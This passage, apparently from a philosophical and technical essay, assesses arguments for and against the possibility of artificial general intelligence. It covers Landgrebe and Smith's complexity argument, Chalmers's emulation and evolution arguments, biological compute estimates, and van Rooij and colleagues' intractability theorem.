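But a learner can succeed without a guarantee. Suppose a program learns to add from examples with three-digit numbers and then has to add ten-digit numbers. The two sets share no examples, so the change in distribution is as large as it can be. If the program has learned to add digit by digit and carry, it will get every new sum right, and if it has memorised the examples, it will get them all wrong. Its success depends on its inductive bias and on whether the new problems follow the same underlying rule, so it can't be predicted from the size of the change alone.

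Some guarantees in learning theory don't assume that the data come from a probability distribution. Suppose a learner must answer a yes-or-no question every day and has a million candidate rules, one of which is always right. Each day it gives the answer chosen by most of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are eliminated. The learner can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, because 20 halvings would leave less than one rule. This limit holds even if the questions come from a non-ergodic process or from an opponent who chooses them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

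This result assumes that a perfect rule is on the list, and going through a realistic list could take far too much computation. More general versions guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the best rule available. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that in human life no rule stays good for long. That may be true of some things, such as fashions or stock prices, but it is a claim about how regular the world is, and they would have to support it separately.

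Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is already false, because language models routinely answer hundred-word requests, and a request that long is almost certain to be a new sequence unless someone has copied it. The prediction is more plausible for problems whose underlying patterns are new, and tests are needed to find out how far a system's abilities extend to such problems. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the current tests, but they accept that flaws in the tests would not prove AGI impossible.

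One of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier predictions now looks wrong. In the first edition of their book, published a few months before ChatGPT's release, they called it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to "any given conversation when taken as a whole". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replied that ChatGPT arguably does this, though without understanding what it produces. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that language models understand anything, but their prediction was about appropriate responses, so it can be wrong even if they are right about understanding.

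### Whether an AGI needs a model of the brain

The argument assumes that a computer can behave intelligently only if it runs an adequate model of a complex system, either the brain that produces intelligent behaviour or the environment where that behaviour occurs.

Applied to the environment, the assumption conflicts with what Landgrebe and Smith write about people. They argue that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, yet the human brain responds adequately to them "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. So a person can respond adequately without an adequate model of the environment. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why a machine would require one, and theirs is that a computer can only execute mathematical models, whereas the brain is itself a complex system and is not limited in this way.

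Simon questions what "cope" means. If coping means doing as well as one would with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people, people do not cope. They cannot predict whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, such as packing both an umbrella and suntan lotion, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Simon also points to the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulated steam engines. It reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast and increases it when the engine runs too slowly, without forecasting the load. It is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's criteria, because engineers can predict how it works. The governor has no general intelligence, but it shows that a simple mechanism can handle disturbances it does not model.

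The phrase "without any preparation" also needs qualifying. An adult who handles a strange situation well has not prepared for that situation but has decades of experience with others. A trained model is in a similar position when it receives a new request. Whether its training has prepared it well enough is an empirical question.

Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how something works, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. He argues that most AI research aims at simulation. There is also no generic human brain to copy. People differ widely in ability, and an AGI only has to come within the human range.

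Simon grants for the sake of argument that fully complex systems resist adequate modelling and that the brain is one of them, but he denies that this makes AGI impossible. He compares the brain to a hurricane. Forecasters cannot work out days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will destroy, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if no one can predict what a particular person will decide in a difficult case. AGI's impossibility would follow if human abilities depended on something that no computation could do as well, but Simon finds no concrete intellectual ability for which anyone has shown this.

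In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith discuss two theoretical replies. The first is based on the universal approximation theorem, under which some neural network can approximate any given continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. They answer correctly that the theorem does not show that training will find this network, and add that intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function at all. They accept that the networks' capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. The second reply is based on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. They regard this principle as an unproven conjecture, but they make a significant concession by not claiming that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. They claim only that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions,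 which for a brain would have to describe about 10²⁶ interacting particles.

This concession changes which of the four claims they are defending. AGI by that route would be impossible in principle if no program could produce the behaviour of a brain. If such a program exists but nobody can find it, the claim is closer to intractability for every method. To establish that, they would have to rule out every way of finding a suitable program. The figure of 10²⁶ particles counts only against measuring a brain and copying it particle by particle, which is not how AI developers work. Developers also do not need to match a particular brain, since any program with the required abilities would do.

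Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even an exact simulation of a brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system. But a living brain is not such a model either, and by their own account it has general intelligence. An exact simulation of a brain, connected to the world through a keyboard and a screen, would type what that brain would have typed.

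### Two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport finds two claims in the first edition. One, which he calls the Epistemic Cannot, is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The other, the Logical Cannot, is that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second. They define a problem as mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution, and they give the halting problem as an example. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He finds passages about "any existing form of mathematics" and "any known type of mathematical model", which support only the first claim.

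To close the gap, the book appeals to the opinions of leading physicists and to the size of the advance required. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." This forecast about mathematicians may be sensible, but Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the mathematics needed to understand motion. The more recent paper makes a stronger forecast, stating a belief that the human mind cannot create such mathematics, but it also offers no proof.

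Rapaport's other main objection is that the book's standard is too high, because it requires exact predictions and, for self-driving cars, the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and he would judge the cars by whether they would have fewer serious accidents in total. All models leave things out, and so does all thinking, because a creature that tried to consider everything could never act. An imperfect model might therefore be enough for AGI.

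Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument requires perfection. They say nobody can explain even how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met, so nobody knows how to reproduce the ability at any level of accuracy. This is a better argument than the demand for exactness, and they are right that nobody can explain the ability. But not knowing how animals do it is the Epistemic Cannot again. Developers also train networks to do things that no one can explain step by step, so reproducing the parrot's ability may not require explaining it.

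The book gives one reason why approximations in particular should fail. The first edition argues that the results of an approximate model "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of chaotic systems if the model runs without correction. If an error of 0.1% doubles at every step, it exceeds 100% after ten steps and the prediction is useless. But if the system takes a new measurement at every step, accurate to 0.1%, the error never exceeds 0.2%. This is why weather forecasters start from fresh observations every day, and why drivers keep looking at the road instead of planning the whole journey in advance. In one of Simon's examples, NASA deliberately struck an asteroid 160 metres wide and seven million miles away, although the equations for several bodies moving under gravity generally have no exact solution and can behave chaotically.

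Rapaport mistakenly suggests that the exponential deviation would put complete models of complex systems in NP and so, unless P equals NP, out of reach. Some problems in NP are easy, and errors can grow exponentially without the running time doing so. If errors double at each step, forecasting ten steps further requires a starting measurement about a thousand times as precise, which gives the computer only three more decimal digits to process. Chaos limits forecasting mainly because measurements are imprecise, which affects people as much as machines.

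### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

More recently, Schlereth (2025) claims in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* to supply the kind of proof that Rapaport asked for. Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level. The central theorem concerns a program that always halts with an answer and is given problems from an infinite range that no program can list. The program is supposed to make arbitrarily large errors, meaning that for any size of error one names, its error on some problem is at least that large. The proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program is close to optimal on every problem, and Schlereth concludes that no program close to optimal on every problem exists.

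The conclusion does not follow. Rice's theorem limits the ability to check programs for a property, but leaves open whether some program has it. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program always outputs 0, but a program that always outputs 0 is easy to write. The stated result also fails whenever errors have a maximum size, since no program's error can then exceed that maximum. Finally, a human-level system doesn't have to be near-optimal on every possible problem, because people are not.

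Schlereth adds that a program with a fixed set of symbols cannot invent new concepts, so one trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But existing symbols can express new concepts, as when Einstein published the idea of relative time in 1905 using ordinary German and mathematical notation his readers already knew. If the theorem were sound, it would show that no machine could, even in principle, come close to the best possible answer on every problem, but AGI requires far less than that.

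## The argument from brains and evolution that AGI is possible

People have general intelligence, and as far as anyone knows they are made of ordinary matter. The existence argument starts from this fact and concludes that AGI is possible in principle:

1. Physical processes produce human intelligence.
2. A computer could simulate those processes closely enough, or do the same job in another way.
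3. A computer that did so could do the cognitive tasks people can do.
4. AGI is therefore possible.

Premise 1 shows only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent. Premise 2 extends the claim to computers and attracts most of the criticism. None of the premises covers how long AGI would take to build, what it would cost or which method would succeed.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

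Two influential versions come from the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), who uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. One version concerns emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
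2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. There will therefore be AI before long, unless something stops people from using their ability.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might stop people are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

Lucas denies that the brain is a machine, because he thinks Gödel's theorem shows that people surpass every machine. Some dualists also deny it, because they believe that nonphysical processes influence the brain and that nobody could reproduce them. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he does not think the question is entirely settled. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their first edition, which Rapaport quotes, that brains "are not machines of any kind". But they are materialists, and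 their case against AGI rests on rejecting the next claim, that people will be able to emulate the brain.

Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also reject that claim, at least for computers. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but these are still physical, and engineers might build a device that uses them. This reply defends the possibility of an intelligent machine by giving up the claim that a computer could be one, so it doesn't help companies trying to build AGI with ordinary processors. It works better against Dreyfus, who was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. He allowed that the brain might be a different sort of mechanism, such as a neural network, which computers can run.

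The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept that an emulation might behave like a person but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. The objection also doesn't matter if AGI means a machine that can do the tasks people do.

Chalmers's other version of the argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". He concludes that people can produce it too, and before long. Engineers have some foresight and evolution had none, so he expects engineers to be much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

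Both versions combine a claim about possibility with a forecast. Chalmers was cautious about the forecast, noting that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The possibility claim doesn't depend on these dates, because if a computer could emulate a brain, AGI is possible even if nobody ever builds it.

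### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The most general defence of premise 2 comes from physics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed what is now the Church-Turing thesis. In Turing's version, a simple computer with unlimited memory could calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited time and paper. The thesis covers only such procedures, not brains or other physical systems. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, under which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

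Deutsch showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. This limit matters little to whether AGI is possible, because an ordinary computer can calculate, to any desired accuracy, what a quantum computer would do. However, the known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

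Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct the argument from this principle as follows. The brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of a system isolated from its surroundings changes according to

state at time t = e^(−iHt/ħ) × starting state

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of the particles. Given H and the starting state, a universal quantum computer could follow the brain's behaviour as accurately as anyone wished. (A real brain is not isolated, but the simulation could include its surroundings.) There is then no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

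One of their three objections is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that current physics has only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or highly idealised settings. This objection does concern whether AGI is possible. Nobody has proved the principle, so the existence argument is not a proof either.

But the argument requires only a weaker claim than the full principle, namely that computers can approximate whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. A brain's temperature shifts by a fraction of a degree over an ordinary day and its molecules jostle at random, yet the person stays intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't depend on details finer than this noise, and a simulation can leave them out. The simulation would soon diverge from the original brain, but so would the same brain in a slightly warmer room. To refute the claim,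 a critic would have to identify a brain process that is essential to intelligence and that no program can approximate. Penrose has proposed one, but most physicists and neuroscientists doubt it. Gaps in current physics are not examples of such a process, because an undiscovered law may still be computable.

Complexity does not rule out computation either. Rapaport points out that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority on complex systems, call such systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that nobody can ever understand them.

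Landgrebe and Smith next object that nobody could obtain the Hamiltonian and starting state of a whole brain. This is true, but it doesn't affect whether a brain could be simulated in principle. They write that this possibility is compatible with their claim that the models can't be obtained in practice. Yet they also write that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". This conflates being computable with being known how to compute, because a process can be computable even if nobody knows the program.

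Chalmers's emulation needs only approximate behaviour, so it might simulate the brain's neurons, which number fewer than 10¹¹, instead of its some 10²⁶ particles. This would still be an enormous job, because the neurons have more than 10¹⁴ connections and no one has mapped them all in any human brain. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will emulate a brain soon.

The remaining objection is that a simulated brain would not predict an open environment. Living brains don't predict one either, so the objection affects neither whether AGI is possible nor whether people can obtain it.

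### The computation in one brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

Carlsmith found the estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms most persuasive. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, then modelling the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another approach starts from the brain's power use of about 20 watts. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith did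 not consider this limit airtight as a bound on the computation needed, but it supports the view that the answer is not vastly higher than the other estimates.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the probability that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10%. He made these estimates in 2020 as a careful non-specialist, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The estimates are also of what would be enough, so a program that works quite differently from a brain might need less.

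A single graphics processor of the time, costing about $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them would supply 10¹⁵. Memory and communication between the processors could be harder to provide, but if the estimate is anywhere near right, running a human-level program is affordable. This estimate, along with the fact that a brain small enough to fit in a skull can hold long conversations, counts against the idea that every program able to hold a long, human-like conversation must be almost as wasteful as Aaronson's lookup table, which would not fit in the universe.

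Carlsmith warned that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train.

The computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns is a rough measure of its training. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would put the total between about 10²² and 10²⁶, and a rate of 10²¹ operations a second would raise it to about 10³⁰.

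This figure leaves out how the brain got its design. A newborn's brain already has a particular structure and particular ways of learning, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

### The computation in evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to account for evolution in a 2020 draft report. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. This standard is based on impact, so it differs somewhat from AGI. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, one of her estimates assumes that training would take as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She supposed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time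 and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. For 10²¹ creatures to perform 10⁴¹ operations in that time, each must perform about 3,000 per second. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons with several thousand connections, so this is roughly one operation per connection per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain implies a rate of between one and ten per connection. The two estimates therefore rest on much the same way of counting operations.

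Evolution's total computation is about 10¹⁷ times that of one brain over 30 years. A machine that could do the brain's 30 years of computation in one second would need about three billion years to do evolution's.

Cotra considered several other possibilities and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Three of them assume a neural network with about the processing power of a brain, but differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

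| What training is assumed to resemble | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's development from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes of experience | 10³² | 15% |
| The same, with feedback after up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
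| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. Her figure for a human lifetime is about 10,000 times the simple product of 10²⁴, partly because things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. There is also direct evidence that 10²⁴ operations alone are not enough. Google's language model PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, was far from AGI.

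The estimates assume the training methods of 2020. Cotra expected those methods to improve and computation to get cheaper, and her median date for a transformative model was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with foreseeing the current AI boom but argues that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Either way, the estimates range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, which is too wide for the biological comparisons alone to settle much about timing.

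In an earlier paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to rerun a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time, and considered neuron models from very crude to very detailed. They concluded that the computer would have to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although the inputs they list give a lower end nearer 10³⁴. With that correction, the total for the year is between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, so Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of the range.

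Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiency. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it involved contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to tell which. However, the count covers only neurons. A faithful rerun would also have to simulate bodies and their surroundings, although a much simpler artificial environment might be enough.

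### The selection effect

All these calculations treat evolution on Earth as a typical run. Shulman and Bostrom explain why it might not be by comparing two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, this takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. In both cases, anyone who can ask which hypothesis is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth seems to provide no evidence either way.

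This doesn't undermine the existence argument, because even a single success shows that physical processes can produce intelligence. But the estimate of the computation required may be far too low. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, repeating the process would take about a million attempts, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would become 10⁴⁷. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, repeating evolution is hopeless.

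Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist, in rooms 1 to 10 (heads), or a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000 (tails). Someone who knows this finds that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should reason as if they had been picked at random from the people who exist. They were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before they learn their room number. Learning it then brings the probability of heads back to one half.

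The Self-Indication Assumption, applied to evolution, overwhelmingly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because that hypothesis implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The objection seems reasonable, since the same assumption would also make it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if that initially had any chance of being true.

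Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows are also only distantly related to humans, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving brains like these from primitive nervous systems therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

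This evidence doesn't rule out that the origin of neurons was a fluke, because all these animals inherited them from a common ancestor. It also may not apply to human-level intelligence, since none of these animals reached that level and their brains may work in ways that don't extend that far.

The timing of evolution also makes it unlikely that intelligence required a long series of improbable steps. If it required n "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence arrived 1.1 billion years before the end, then the fraction of planets where intelligence evolves at least as early as it did on Earth, among those where it evolves at all, is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. This is 21% for seven hard steps and about one in 70,000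 for fifty. The same model suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would also fit the timing.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems fair, and the support is strongest for the evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows.

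### What follows for current methods

The existence argument gives good reason to reject the claim that AGI is impossible. That claim is true only if intelligence depends on something nonphysical or on a physical process that no machine could approximate, and there is little evidence for either.

The argument provides much less support for any particular way of building AGI. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human intelligence to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. The comparison is apt, but birds were no evidence that a person could fly by strapping on wings and flapping them. Evolution works by variation and selection among living things, and a child learns by acting in the world with an evolved brain. Developers train language models mostly on text, using gradients to adjust the models'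 weights. Similarly, the success of evolution and of children's learning doesn't show whether this kind of training can produce AGI.

The compute estimates don't settle this either, because neither 10²⁴ nor 10⁴¹ operations is a limit on what gradient-based training would need to reach AGI. It might need far fewer than 10⁴¹ because its search is more directed than evolution's, or it might fail after any number of operations because it searches the wrong set of possible systems.

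The argument gives some reason to doubt claims that every method of finding an AGI is intractable. Evolution produced human intelligence with finite resources, although it may have needed enormous luck. This single success doesn't contradict a theorem about how the resources needed grow across a whole family of problems. Children are harder to reconcile with claims of intractability, because almost all of them reach general intelligence within about twenty years, so luck can't be the explanation. Their advantage is the brain they start with. Anyone who claims to prove that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn therefore has to say what they assume the learner starts with.

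## A claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned efficiently

Van Rooij and colleagues assume nothing about what the learner starts with, because they want their theorem to cover every possible learner. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. They claim that no method can find such a program from examples of human behaviour without needing resources that grow beyond what is feasible.

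The claim is that learning human-like behaviour is intractable for every method, not that it is impossible in principle. Press coverage made the claim sound stronger. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes van Rooij as calling the creation of AGI "impossible", whereas the paper itself uses the phrase "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

### Dr. Ingenia's task

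The argument starts with a thought experiment about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI using machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as needed, all free of errors, irrelevant details and sampling bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The standard for success is also extremely low.

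Real engineers have none of these advantages. Much of their data comes from the internet without its original context, and they often cannot tell which situation led to which behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia these advantages on purpose, arguing that if the task is infeasible under ideal conditions, it must also be infeasible under worse ones. That reasoning is sound as long as Ingenia's task is easier than the real one in every respect. The main objection to the proof is that Ingenia's task is much harder in one respect.

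### The formal problem

The formal version of Ingenia's task, AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

*Given:* a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a description L_A, of length at most K, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for a situation s drawn from D_n.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones |
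| n | The length of that string, which measures how complex the situations are |
| B, and its size \|B\| | All possible behaviours, written as strings of a fixed length m |
| B_s, and its size \|B_s\| | The behaviours people might show in situation s |
| D, or D_n | The distribution of situation-behaviour pairs, for situations of length n |
| A, and A(s) | The algorithm that Ingenia finds, and what it does in situation s |
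| L_A | The text of a program for A, in a language that can express at least neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines |
| K | The longest program Ingenia has room to store |
| δ(n) | The required chance that the method succeeds, given the luck of the sampling |
| ε(n) | The required margin over random guessing |

The functions δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small but must be non-negligible. This means that, for some fixed d, they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. At n = 100, for example, 1/n² is one in 10,000. A function such as 1/2ⁿ is negligible because it eventually falls below 1/nᵈ for every fixed d.

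The standard is low. Suppose behaviours are strings of 10 bits, giving 1,024 possible behaviours, and people might show 16 of these in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 16/1,024, or about 1.6%, of the time. With n = 100 and both functions equal to 1/n, the algorithm has to behave acceptably in only about 2.6% of situations, and the method that finds it may fail 99 times out of 100.

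Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the language to algorithms that run in polynomial time, so any difficulty lies in finding the program rather than in running it.

### Perfect-vs-Chance and the reduction

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a number k and a way to sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It also comes with a promise that one of these two cases holds:

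- **Perfect:** some efficient program M of length at most k always gives the right answer, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- **Chance:** every program M of length at most k does almost no better than guessing, so Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n) above. If δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the permitted margin over guessing is about 10⁻¹⁹. The task is to decide which case holds.

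Telling the two cases apart is hard, even though they are very different, because a few samples do not reveal whether some short program fits them all, and there are about 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs to consider. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved a result which implies that the problem is NP-hard, settling a question that the theorist Ker-I Ko had raised about thirty years earlier.

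Van Rooij and colleagues then show that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the one appropriate behaviour out of two, so that guessing succeeds half the time. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the instance. It returns a program of length at most k.
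3. Repeat this many times, because a single run may succeed only with probability δ(n).
4. Test every returned program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats guessing, and "chance" if it does not.

Suppose again that n is 100 and that δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n. In the perfect case, each run has at least a 1% chance of returning a program that is right at least 51% of the time, so 459 runs give a 99% chance of getting at least one such program. Testing each program on 250,000 fresh samples reliably distinguishes 51% accuracy from 50%. In the chance case, no program of length k or less can pass the test, so the learning method cannot return one that does. The numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially with n.

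An efficient learning method would therefore give an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance and, through Hirahara's result, for every problem in NP. Both reductions involve random choices, so the algorithm would too. The theorem, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, therefore depends on the conjecture that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve with high probability by making random choices. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists this conjecture and P ≠ NP as the unproven assumptions behind arguments of this type. The conjecture about BPP is the stronger assumption, but theorists widely believe it. The phrase "provably infeasible" omits this dependence on an unproven conjecture, though the omission is not the argument's main weakness.

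Van Rooij and colleagues also write that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples. The theorem does not establish this, because the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to K. The computation needed, however, grows too large to be feasible.

### What the limit on program length contributes

The limit K is essential to the reduction. In the chance case, every program of length k or less fails, but a longer program might succeed. If the learning method could return such a program, that program would pass the test in step 5, and the procedure would wrongly answer "perfect".

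In Hirahara's theorem, either some program of length s predicts perfectly or every program of length up to s × n^ε fails, where ε is 1 divided by a fixed power of log log n. The theorem doesn't specify the power, but if it were 1, n^ε would be about 25 for inputs of a million bits. The result doesn't cover learners that can return programs longer than s × n^ε.

His hard instances are easy for such a learner. In each one, the answer is 1 if a certain selection of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each sample therefore gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a selection that fits the samples. With inputs of 1,000 bits, about 70,000 samples are enough for a 99% chance of at most 1% error, and a laptop can solve the equations in seconds. The resulting program is a list of 1,000 bits and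 a short routine for using it. The NP-hard question is whether a much shorter program would do as well.

Hirahara makes that question hard with encryption. Roughly speaking, each example contains the answer split into pieces, each locked with its own long random key. Certain combinations of pieces are enough to recover the answer. A program must store the keys it uses, so the shortest accurate program uses the fewest keys. Finding the smallest sufficient set of keys is hard, but Gaussian elimination needs only a sufficient set, not the smallest one.

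An AI developer would be in the same position as someone using Gaussian elimination, since a working program is useful even if a shorter one exists. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the engineer's available memory, which the engineer can increase to a larger K′ by buying more. They take this to mean that a machine-learning approach has to work for larger and larger values of K′. But for any of Hirahara's instances, the learning problem is easy when K′ is slightly larger than the input length.

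Removing the limit while relying only on NP-hardness is difficult. Hirahara observes that raising his factor from n^ε to 1.01n would settle a major open question about whether NP problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on average. In *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning*, Goldberg and Kabanets (2025) proved a similar result for learning logic circuits, with a similar limit on size. They call NP-hardness without the limit "elusive" for ordinary circuits. However, they proved it for a variant that uses programs for a machine with random-access memory, and think it is probably true more generally.

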